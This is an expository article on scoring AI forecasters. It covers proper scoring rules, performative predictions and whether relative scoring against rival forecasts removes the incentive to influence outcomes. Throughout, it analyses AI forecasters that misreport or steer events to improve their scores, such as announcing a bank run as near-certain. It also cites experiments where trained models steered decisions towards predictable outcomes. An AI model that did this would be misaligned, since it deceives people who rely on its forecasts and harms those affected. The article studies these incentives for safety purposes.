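# Relative and absolute scoring of AI forecasters: can competition remove the incentive to influence outcomes?

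## What is an AI forecaster, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI forecaster is an AI system that takes a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March, and answers with a probability. Writers on AI safety were interested in such systems long before any worked well. They call the general type an AI oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions about the world and does not pursue goals in it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the oracle as a design proposed for safety, on the grounds that a system that only predicts could be less dangerous than one that acts and still have many uses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces the proposal to work by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An oracle's safety depends partly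 on what its training rewards, which is usually a high score for accuracy.

By late 2026 AI forecasters are commercial products. A typical one is a frontier language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Developers train such systems on questions whose answers are already known. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket in *AlphaBet*. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional forecasting record). The Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the humans on it in July 2026 (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the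 human figures date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone. Results are also close in contests with new human forecasts. Two AI systems beat all 600 or more human entrants in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. In a separate match that season, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints the forecasts of three AI companies beside those of human experts. The same companies sell forecasts of what would follow from a policy, though Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on such conditional questions.

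### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 or, for a question with several possible answers, a set of such numbers that add up to 1. It is harder to score than a yes-or-no prediction. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been good, since events with a 70% chance do not happen three times in ten.

A scoring rule deals with this by formula. It takes the forecast p and the outcome x and returns a number, S(p, x), with higher numbers better. Two rules recur throughout the field. For a yes-or-no question, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

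S(p, x) = −(p − x)².

Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the same forecast earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The two rules differ most when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. The worst possible Brier score is −1, but the log score has no lower bound, and a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores negative infinity.

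Both rules are in daily use as training rewards. Ye and colleagues reward their agent with the Brier score, and so does *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment that puts questions to agents while the answers are still open and gives −1, the worst possible mark, for an answer that is not a valid probability. The log score is older in AI than any forecasting product: as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text. (Published results often drop the minus sign from the Brier score, so that lower is better. By that convention a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, the figure in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). For questions with many answers the squared errors add up across the answers and the numbers run higher; Ye and colleagues report that training cut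 their model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark.)

What recommends these two formulas over others is their behaviour on average. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of forecast p when the true chance is q, and take an event with a true chance of 0.3. A forecaster who reports 0.3 can expect a Brier score of

0.3 × −(0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × −(0.3 − 0)² = −0.147 − 0.063 = −0.21.

A forecaster who reports 0.5 gets −0.25 whatever happens. For a general report p, the expected score is −(p − 0.3)² − 0.21, so any departure from 0.3 lowers the expected score by the square of its size. The expected log score is also higher for a report of 0.3 (−0.61) than for 0.5 (−0.69).

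A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected score is highest only when the forecaster reports its true belief. In symbols, S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. A rule can easily lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, and the forecaster believed the event had a 0.3 chance, the expected score of reporting p would be −0.3 − 0.4p. This is highest at p = 0, so the forecaster would do best to report that the event is impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that an AI model has explicit probabilities against which to compare its reports, and calling these probabilities "beliefs" need not imply anything about the model's inner life.

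Strict properness applies to the average score. On a single question, the worse forecast often scores higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 250 outcomes by Mantic, a forecasting startup. Under the log score, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time. The calibrated forecast still scored much better on average, because the overconfident one's losses were large. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy for a forecaster that wants to maximize its expected score, but not necessarily for one that wants to come first on a given question.

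### When the forecast changes the event

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. In the calculation above, the true chance stayed at 0.3 whatever the forecaster reported. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, stated the assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring, where he wrote that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), most later work relies on the same assumption without stating it.

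The assumption is reasonable for a weather forecast. It can fail in at least three ways for an AI forecaster:

- **People act on a published forecast.** Drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will be busy. Hudson lists weightier cases: forecasts of inflation affect what consumers do and so affect inflation, and forecasts of crime affect where police forces send their officers.
- **The forecast decides an action.** A government might ask what unemployment will be under each of two budgets and adopt the budget with the better answer. Each answer is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if a named action is taken, and between them the answers determine which future comes about.
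- **The forecaster acts directly.** A system that can send messages, spend money or run code on other people's machines has means of changing an outcome that do not pass through its forecast at all. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz to the effect that certainty about a person's whereabouts tomorrow requires putting them there.

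In the *AlphaBet* set-up, the agent searches the news up to a past date and forecasts an event that has since happened. It can search, read and compute, but it can't alter the result, so training doesn't directly reward influencing outcomes. Hudson gives four ways the behaviour could still appear. First, a model might search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, taking into account the forecast's own effects. Second, training methods or commercial competition might select models whose forecasts happen to bring about outcomes that are easy to predict. Third, a model trained only on past events might still pursue a high score when used in a setting where it can affect events. Fourth, future developers may build powerful models by some process other than today's step-by-step adjustment of weights. All four are hypothetical. The third seems the most pressing because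 forecasters are now normally trained on resolved questions and then used on open ones.

The literature calls a forecast performative when it changes the probability of what it predicts. To reason about such forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues write the chance of the event as a function f(p) of the announced forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after it has been announced. Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

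f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the three fixed points. If the forecaster announces a 10% chance, enough depositors stay calm for the chance to be 10%, while an announcement of 90% makes enough of them panic for it to be 90%. Announcing a forecast between the fixed points makes it inaccurate. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to a true chance of 24.6%.

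Fixed points are a sensible standard of honesty because a reader can rely on the number. If the announced p can be far from the resulting f(p), the reader can conclude nothing from the forecast. But accuracy after the announcement is a weak requirement. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both meet it, and a depositor or a finance minister would care which one is announced. Oesterheld and colleagues say that ideally an oracle would not consider how to influence the world at all, and that failing this, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

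A fixed point may also fail to exist. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 wave is above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the wave and any other forecast guarantees it, so no forecast can be correct. This happens because f jumps at one half. If f is continuous, as in the bank run, at least one fixed point exists.

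If the bank-run forecaster is scored with the Brier score, its expected score for announcing p is S(p, f(p)), because announcing p sets the probability of a run to f(p), and the forecast is judged against that probability.

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
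| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly inaccurate, since the announcement produces a run with probability 94.6%, but the forecaster loses less from that error than it gains from making the outcome nearly certain. Under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for certainty that turns out to be wrong, the best announcement is still about 0.97. In this case, a strictly proper rule rewards a forecaster with some influence for ruining a bank. With slightly different numbers, the best announcement would have been that the bank is safe, because the general form of proper scores favours outcomes that are nearly certain, whichever outcome that is.

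### Absolute and relative scoring

The newspaper's forecaster is scored absolutely, meaning that its reward depends only on its own forecast and the outcome. Relative scoring instead compares the forecaster's score with that of another forecast of the same outcome. In the earlier example, where the true chance is 0.3, a forecaster who reports 0.3 has an expected score of −0.21, and a rival who reports 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25, so the forecaster's expected relative score is 0.04. Competitions already use relative scoring. The 0.26 points in the match between professionals and bots is a head-to-head score, where zero would mean that the two sides did equally well.

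Organisers like relative scores because they adjust for the difficulty of the questions. An easy question raises everybody's score, so it gives nobody an advantage. Relative scores may also be useful for safety, because a forecaster that makes the world easier to predict may make it easier for its rivals too. Does rewarding forecasters for beating other forecasts, rather than for accuracy alone, remove their incentive to influence what happens? Where it does, do forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe?

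## Why do proper scores reward predictable outcomes?

In the newspaper example, the best policy was to announce that a bank run was certain, because an accurate forecaster's Brier score is highest when the outcome is certain. Switching to another strictly proper rule would not remove this reward for predictability, because it is part of the mathematical form that all such rules share.

McCarthy found the form in 1956 for questions with finitely many answers, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the complete version to a 2007 article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, but the theorem and its proof already appear in their 2005 technical report behind that article, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For a question with two answers, the proof uses little more than the properties of straight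 lines.

### Tangent lines to a curve

Take a yes-or-no question. Once the forecaster has reported p, only two rewards are possible: S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected score is their weighted average,

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The expected score for each report is a straight line when plotted against q, so the forecaster chooses a line by choosing a report. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.3 gives a line that falls from −0.09 at q = 0 to −0.49 at q = 1, and a report of 0.5 gives a horizontal line at −0.25.

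A forecaster who believes the chance is q does best with whichever line is highest at q. If the rule is proper, that is the line for the report q. So the honest score G(q) = S(q, q) traces the upper edge of all the lines together. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, which means that it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The line for report p touches this curve at q = p and nowhere rises above it, so it is a tangent. Its height at the point of contact is G(p), its slope is g(p) = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), and its equation is

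S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

By the theorem, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this representation for some convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches. If G has a corner, g(p) can be the slope of any line that touches the corner from below, called a subgradient. With more than two answers, p, q and g become lists with one entry per answer, the product becomes a sum over the answers, and the tangent lines become tangent planes.

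The proof of the first direction starts from any strictly convex curve G and scores each report p by the tangent line to G at p. This line lies below G everywhere except at p. If the forecaster believes q, the expected score S(p, q) is therefore less than G(q) whenever p differs from q, and equals G(q) when the report is honest. So only an honest report maximizes the expected score.

For the other direction, start from a strictly proper rule. Pick two different chances a and b and a point between them, m = λa + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1. The line for report m is straight, so

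G(m) = S(m, m) = λS(m, a) + (1 − λ)S(m, b).

A forecaster who reports m when the truth is a has a lower expected score than an honest one, so S(m, a) < G(a), and similarly S(m, b) < G(b). Hence G(m) < λG(a) + (1 − λ)G(b), so G is strictly convex. The line for m meets G at m and lies below it elsewhere, so its slope is a subgradient of G at m, as the theorem requires.

For the two common rules the ingredients are as follows. The last row is the gap between the curve and the tangent line.

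| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest score G(q) | −q(1 − q) | q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) |
| Slope g(p) | 2p − 1 | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Curvature g′(p) | 2 | 1/(p(1 − p)) |
| Divergence D(q, p) | (p − q)² | q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) |

### Predictability and misreporting

The gap in the last row is the Bregman divergence, the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting p when the truth is q. Since D(q, p) = G(q) − S(p, q), the expected score splits into two parts:

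S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p).

G(q) depends only on the event's true probability, q. Under the Brier score it is −0.25 for an event with an even chance, −0.21 for a chance of 30%, −0.09 for 10% and 0 for certainty. D(q, p) is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero for an honest report. When the forecaster can't affect the event, q and G(q) are fixed, so it can improve its score only by reducing the penalty. This is why proper scoring works in the ordinary case. If the forecaster can change q, it can also raise its score by increasing G(q).

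Statisticians have long known that G(q) makes forecasters' scores harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different places or seasons confuses the forecasters' skill with the predictability of the weather. A forecaster who happens to work in a dry climate gets a high G(q), and one who can influence outcomes could raise G(q) deliberately by making them more predictable.

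A forecaster gains more from influencing an outcome if it can revise its report. Suppose it has reported 0.3 under the Brier score and can then lower the chance of the event to 0.2. If its report is fixed, its expected score moves along the tangent line, whose slope is −0.4, and rises by 0.04. If it can also change its report to 0.2, its expected score moves along the curve itself, from −0.21 to −0.16, and rises by 0.05. The slope of the tangent line is the forecaster's stake in the outcome. For both rules in the table, the stake is zero at p = 0.5 and grows towards the extremes. At a report of 0.99, it is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score.

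The second case matters for a system that can act directly, because it doesn't need to misreport. It can make the event less likely and then accurately report the new probability, so its forecasts would pass any calibration test.

The same curve that rewards predictability also rewards research, so the reward isn't simply a design mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and can look something up that will move its estimate to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. Looking it up raises its expected Brier score from −0.21 to the average of −0.09 and −0.25, which is −0.17. A developer wants this incentive, but the score depends only on the report and the outcome, so a forecaster who found out what would happen scores the same as one who arranged it.

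### Why the curve cannot be flat

No strictly proper absolute rule leaves an honest forecaster indifferent between all distributions. That would require G, the forecaster's expected score, to be flat, and the proof above shows that G is strictly convex. G(0.3) is therefore below the average of G(0.2) and G(0.4), so the three values can't all be equal. The same holds for any other three equally spaced chances.

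If G were flat, every tangent line would be level and at the same height, so every report would earn the same reward. The forecaster would have no reason to manipulate the event, but also no reason to report the truth. Reducing the curvature of G therefore involves a trade-off. For small errors, D(q, p) is approximately half the curvature times (p − q)², so a rule with little curvature hardly penalises misreporting. Scaling the whole rule down does not help either. Dividing all rewards by a hundred divides both the gain from manipulation and the penalty for misreporting by a hundred, so the best report stays the same.

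The curvature also has a practical meaning, which Gneiting and Raftery take from work by the statistician Mark Schervish. Suppose a farmer covers the crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%. The curvature of G at 0.2 is the weight that the scoring rule gives to decisions with that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. If G were straight between 0.15 and 0.25, the forecaster would lose nothing by reporting one probability in that range instead of another, and the farmer could get bad advice.

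Scoring rules that are proper but not strictly proper can also reward predictable outcomes. One such rule gives a score of 1 if the answer the forecaster called likelier is correct, and 0 otherwise. Its G is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V with its lowest point at one half. The forecaster no longer has a reason to report exact probabilities, but it still gains from making the outcome more certain.

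A developer can also add a term to the score that depends only on the outcome. If the forecaster receives an extra b whenever the event happens, the honest score becomes G(q) + bq. This changes the curve's slope but not its curvature. It also doesn't affect which report is best when the chance is fixed, so the rule remains strictly proper. For the Brier score with b = 1, the honest score is q², and the forecaster always gains from making the event more likely. With b = −1, it is q² − 2q, and the forecaster always gains from making the event less likely.

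In the bank-run example, a payment of 0.05 whenever the bank survives would lower the forecaster's best announcement from certainty of a run to about 3%, and the chance of a run would be about 8%. That is much better, but whoever sets the payment has to know in advance which outcome is good, and the forecaster is still not neutral because it has an incentive to bring that outcome about.

A payment can also make the curve level at a single point. With b = 0.4 the honest Brier score is q² − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 0.3. A forecaster starting there gains nothing from a tiny push, but a larger push in either direction still pays, and to choose b the developer would need to know already that the chance was 0.3. What would be needed is an adjustment that cancels G at every q, and a payment fixed for each outcome in advance can't do this, since it only adds a straight line. (A rival's forecast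 of the same event supplies information that a fixed payment lacks, which is why relative scoring is worth trying.)

### A forecaster with a little influence

In the bank-run example the forecaster had a great deal of influence. The effect is easier to follow when there is less. Take an event with a base chance of 0.3 and suppose that announcing p moves the true chance a fifth of the way from 0.3 towards p:

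f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3).

The only fixed point is 0.3. If the forecaster announces 0.3, nothing moves, the forecast is accurate, and the expected Brier score is −0.21.

Now let d = p − 0.3 be the distance between the announcement and the base chance. The event's chance becomes 0.3 + 0.2d, and the announcement is wrong by 0.8d. The two parts of the expected score are

G(f(p)) = −(0.3 + 0.2d)(0.7 − 0.2d) = −0.21 − 0.08d + 0.04d²

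and

D(f(p), p) = (0.8d)² = 0.64d².

Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.21 − 0.08d − 0.60d², which is highest at d = −0.08/1.20, or about −0.067. The forecaster therefore does best to announce 0.233, which makes the event's chance 0.287 and lowers the expected loss (the score without its minus sign) from 0.210 to 0.207. The forecaster gains about 0.0055 through G by making the event less likely, and loses about 0.0028 because its forecast is five percentage points too low.

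Near the honest report, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in direct proportion to the error. However weak the forecast's influence on the event, some small misreport therefore raises the expected score, unless the curve of an honest forecast's expected score against the event's probability is level at the honest report.

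The forecaster misreports more when it has more influence. If the true chance moves by a share α of the displacement instead of a fifth, the same algebra gives d = −0.4α/(2 − 4α). At α = 0.375, d is −0.3, so the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting a chance of zero, although the true chance is still nearly 19%.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that, under this kind of influence, no symmetric, strictly proper rule makes the honest report even a local optimum unless the base chance is 0, ½ or 1. If forecasts pull the chance towards them, the forecaster exaggerates, reporting too low a probability below ½ and too high a probability above it. If an extreme forecast instead pushes the chance back towards ½, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win, the forecaster shades its reports towards ½.

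Chan then adds audits, with an expected fine that grows with the gap between the report and the original chance. Larger fines bring the best report closer to the truth but never all the way, because the fine, like the penalty D, is negligible for very small lies. As a remedy, Chan suggests combining a constant score with audits. This requires an auditor with some independent knowledge of the true chance, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit fine on an algorithm.

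### How inaccurate the best report can be

The same reasoning gives a formula for the error. The forecaster's expected score for announcing p is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). Its derivative with respect to p is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term pulls the announcement towards the chance it produces. The second measures what the forecaster gains by moving the chance. Unless the best announcement is exactly 0 or 1, the two terms cancel there, and so

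p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p) / g′(p).

The error equals the forecaster's influence (how far the chance moves per unit change in the announcement) times its stake in the outcome, divided by the curvature. In the example, this is 0.2 × (−0.533)/2 = −0.053, which matches the five points found above.

The error vanishes only if the influence or the stake is zero at exactly that announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no fixed point is an optimal report, except possibly fixed points at the edge, where some answer has a probability of 0 or 1. They also show that a fixed point can fail to be optimal even when f shrinks every change in the announcement. For any strictly proper rule and any chance strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct such an f whose only fixed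 point is at that chance, but for which the rule rewards a different report. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error from the same three quantities. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error is at most half the influence, so a forecaster with an influence of 0.2 is off by at most ten percentage points. Under the log score, the limit for the same forecaster is about 4.5 points, because the log score's curvature is large near 0 and 1, where the stake is also large. In numerical tests with straight-line functions f, the largest errors reached these bounds for any influence up to 0.5. Above that, the error shrinks because the chance follows the announcement so closely that nearly every announcement turns out accurate.

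A small forecast error is poor evidence that a forecaster is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a function that gives the event's probability for each forecast. It starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97, and levels off at 0.8. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of −0.16. A forecaster who instead announces that the event is impossible lowers its probability from 80% to 2.4% and gets a better expected score of −0.024, because the forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points.

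### Choosing a better rule

The error depends on the ratio of stake to curvature, and for yes-or-no questions some rules keep this ratio small everywhere. One example is G(p) = e^(Kp)/K for some large number K. Then g(p) is e^(Kp), the curvature is K times g(p), and the error is at most the influence divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules like this to show that, for any known limit on the influence, the error can be made as small as one likes.

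Limiting the error in this way makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error below one percentage point with an influence of 0.2, K must be 20. The penalty for a given misreport is then about 22,000 (e^10) times as large when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn to predict well in one range and barely at all in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee is uneven in this way. The unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even within the range from 25% to 75%.

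These rules also don't remove the forecaster's interest in the outcome. An exponential G rises from 0 to 1, so the forecaster always gains from making the event more likely. In the bank run example with K = 20, the forecaster's best announcement is about 95%, which makes the chance of a run about 93%. The forecast is accurate to within about two points, but the bank is still likely to be ruined. Oesterheld and colleagues note that when there are several fixed points, the convexity of G always favours either the highest or the lowest.

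With three or more possible answers, as when a central bank may raise, hold or cut its rate, even the accuracy guarantee is lost. For any given limit on the influence, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which for small influences is at least proportional to the influence. This is because, with three answers, G is a surface over a triangle of distributions, and it has contours along which its height is constant. Some stretch of contour is always nearly straight, so the tangent plane barely turns as the report moves along it, and misreporting in that direction lowers the expected score only a little. If the misreport also moves the real distribution to where G is higher, the forecaster gains from it.

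Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five answers under the Brier score to see how large the errors typically are. They generated 1,000 random linear functions from forecasts to distributions, stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, and found the optimal report in the remaining 948. The average distance between the optimal report and the distribution it produced was 0.100. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.100 could mean that one answer was overstated by seven percentage points and another understated by seven. In a quarter of the runs, the distance exceeded 0.138. The optimal report was farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

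The size of the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five answers (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). This fits the formula, in which the stake is zero at an even spread. The simulated forecasters had far more influence than most real ones would, because the whole distribution depended on the forecast, so the figures are best read as showing what can happen when forecasts strongly affect outcomes.

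### How a trained model could acquire the incentive

Whether a trained model would learn to give the reports with the highest expected score depends on the training method. The first term of the derivative above rewards accuracy and the second rewards influence. Standard supervised training compares the forecast with the observed outcome and adjusts the model as if the forecast had not affected the outcome, so on average it follows only the first term. In the example with a base chance of 0.3, a model that announces 0.3 would stay there. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that when this kind of training settles, it tends to do so at a fixed point. Which fixed point it finds depends on accidents such as the starting values, not on which is most predictable.

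Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries out reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely, regardless of why they scored well. The score therefore includes any effect the report had on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, optimize the full expected score, including the second term. That term is zero for past events, but training on open questions could make it nonzero, to the extent that the model's forecasts or actions reach the people involved.

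The training signal would often be weak. In the 0.3 example, the best lie gains 0.0027 per question, while the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging over n questions shrinks the noise to 0.18/√n, so it takes about 4,700 questions to bring the noise down to the size of the gain. If the influence were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best report would be 0, the gain would be 0.06, and about nine questions would be enough. Training is therefore unlikely to teach a model by accident to exploit a slight influence, but it could quickly teach a model to exploit a strong one.

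Selecting among models by average score can have the same effect, even if each model learns by the supervised method, because it favors the higher-scoring model regardless of why its score is higher. Automated searches over training settings can have the same problem if they rank settings by the resulting models' scores.

Two other routes on Hudson's list, search over reports and generalisation from past events, concern what happens inside the model. On past events, a model that reports what it expects and a model that picks whichever report would score highest give identical answers, so the data alone don't determine which one a developer gets. Once reports have consequences, the second model would report 0.233 in the example without having been rewarded for doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider the more benign possibility that a model trained on historical data never learns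 to take its own effects into account.

There is some experimental evidence that training can produce this behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that change the data they will later see. For example, a recommendation system judged by how accurately it predicts users' clicks can improve its accuracy by changing its users or by changing which users it has. They found that the choice of training method could reveal a hidden incentive. Population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner at once and replaces weak performers with copies of strong ones, could lead to high failure rates on their tests. As a remedy, they tried moving learners between environments so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in small test environments but not well in the recommendation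 experiments.

Hudson trained forecasters in an artificial decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker used the model's conditional forecasts to choose an action, and the training gradient ran through that choice, so it included the second term of the derivative. The models learned to steer the decision towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy on the chosen actions went up, while their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The worse a forecast for an action became, the more training pushed the model to keep that action from being chosen, which also removed the pressure to correct the forecast. Because the path from forecast to outcome was deliberately built into the training, the experiment is stronger evidence of what the incentive does than of how easily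 a model would pick it up by accident.

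## What does scoring against another forecast cancel?

G(q), the part of a proper score that rewards predictability, depends on the event, not the forecaster. The scores of two forecasts of the same event therefore contain the same G(q), and subtracting one score from the other removes it.

Let p be a forecaster's report and b the baseline, the forecast whose score the scorer subtracts. If the event's true chance is q, the report has an expected score of G(q) − D(q, p) and the baseline has an expected score of G(q) − D(q, b). The expected relative score is the difference:

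S(p, q) − S(b, q) = [G(q) − D(q, p)] − [G(q) − D(q, b)] = D(q, b) − D(q, p).

So the forecaster's expected relative score is the baseline's error minus the forecaster's own, both measured by the Bregman divergence. This holds for any proper rule and any number of possible answers. In the earlier example, the true chance was 0.3, the forecaster reported 0.3 and its rival reported 0.5. The forecaster's Brier error is 0 and the rival's is 0.04, so the expected relative score is 0.04.

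The true chance q still appears in both terms, so a forecaster might still gain by changing it, depending on how the baseline's error changes with q.

For the Brier score the difference also has a simple form as a bet. Multiplying out (q − b)² − (q − p)² gives

2(p − b)(q − m), where m = (p + b)/2.

This is the expected profit from buying 2(p − b) units of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price of m per unit, where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts. A forecaster who reports 0.7 against a baseline of 0.5 in effect buys 0.4 units at 0.6 each, gaining 0.16 if the event happens and losing 0.24 if it doesn't.

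The log-score version is a standard result in the theory of gambling. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) considers a gambler who stakes all her money on every horse race and divides it among the horses. If p is her division of the money, b the set of probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds and q the true chances, her wealth grows in the long run at the rate log c + D(q, b) − D(q, p), where c measures the generosity of the odds and equals 1 when they are fair. At fair odds, races with an almost certain winner can give her no long-run growth if the odds already reflect that certainty. If she divides her money exactly as the odds imply, she gets back c times her stake whichever horse wins. Similarly, a forecaster who copies the baseline has a relative score of exactly zero whatever happens.

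### A fixed baseline

The simplest baseline is a number chosen in advance, such as how often similar events have happened. An honest forecaster has no error of its own, so it scores D(q, b). With b fixed, D(q, b) is the curve G minus its tangent line at b, so it is as convex as G and has its minimum, zero, at q = b. The forecaster therefore gains by moving the event's chance away from the baseline in either direction.

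Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening and an honest forecaster can move that chance to 0 or 1. Under the absolute Brier score, either move raises its expected score by 0.21. Relative scoring subtracts the score of a baseline forecast, and with a baseline of 0.3 the forecaster's expected score is (q − 0.3)², where q is the event's chance. Moving the chance to 0 then gives 0.09 and moving it to 1 gives 0.49, so the forecaster now prefers the outcome that was less likely.

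Subtracting a fixed baseline's score does not remove the incentive, because that score depends only on the outcome. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation* states that in general, adding a term of this kind to a scoring rule leaves every divergence unchanged. Here, the subtraction adds 0.49 to the forecaster's score if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Apart from the constant 0.09, this is the same 0.4 bonus that made the honest Brier score flat at a probability of 0.3 in the previous section.

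Absolute scoring is equivalent to scoring against a fixed baseline. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% earns −0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting that from a forecaster's score doesn't change the forecaster's incentives. The same is true of the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the forecasting site's Baseline score, a log score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast of a yes-or-no question earns 100. A forecaster who honestly reports 80% can expect 28 points. If it could raise the event's chance to 99% and report that, it could expect 92.

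Changing the baseline changes which way the forecaster wants to push. Take the event with a base chance of 0.3 whose true chance moves a fifth of the way towards the announcement. If the forecaster announces 0.3 + d, its expected Brier score relative to a fixed baseline b is

(0.3 − b)² + 0.4(0.3 − b)d − 0.60d²,

which is highest at d = (0.3 − b)/3.

| Fixed baseline | Best announcement | Resulting chance |
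|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as absolute scoring) | 0.233 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.293 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.313 |

Only a baseline of 0.3 makes the honest announcement best, and whoever sets it would have to know the answer already.

Historical baselines are most troubling for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and the baseline is also 1%, a forecaster who makes the event certain earns 0.98 under the Brier score, while one who prevents it earns 0.0001. Under the log score, they earn 4.6 and 0.01. Under absolute Brier scoring, both would gain about 0.01. Many rare events are disasters, so a baseline meant to reward skill could give a forecaster with enough influence a much stronger reason to cause one.

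### An honest rival with the same knowledge

If the baseline b is the report of another forecaster who knows the true chance q and reports it, then b always equals q. D(q, b) is therefore zero, and the first forecaster's expected reward is −D(q, p). It earns zero for an honest report, whether the event is a coin toss or a certainty, and loses exactly as much for misreporting as it would under absolute scoring.

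No strictly proper absolute rule can make the honest reward flat, because its G is always curved. Scoring against an informed rival can make it flat while still penalizing misreporting, because the rival's report changes with q.

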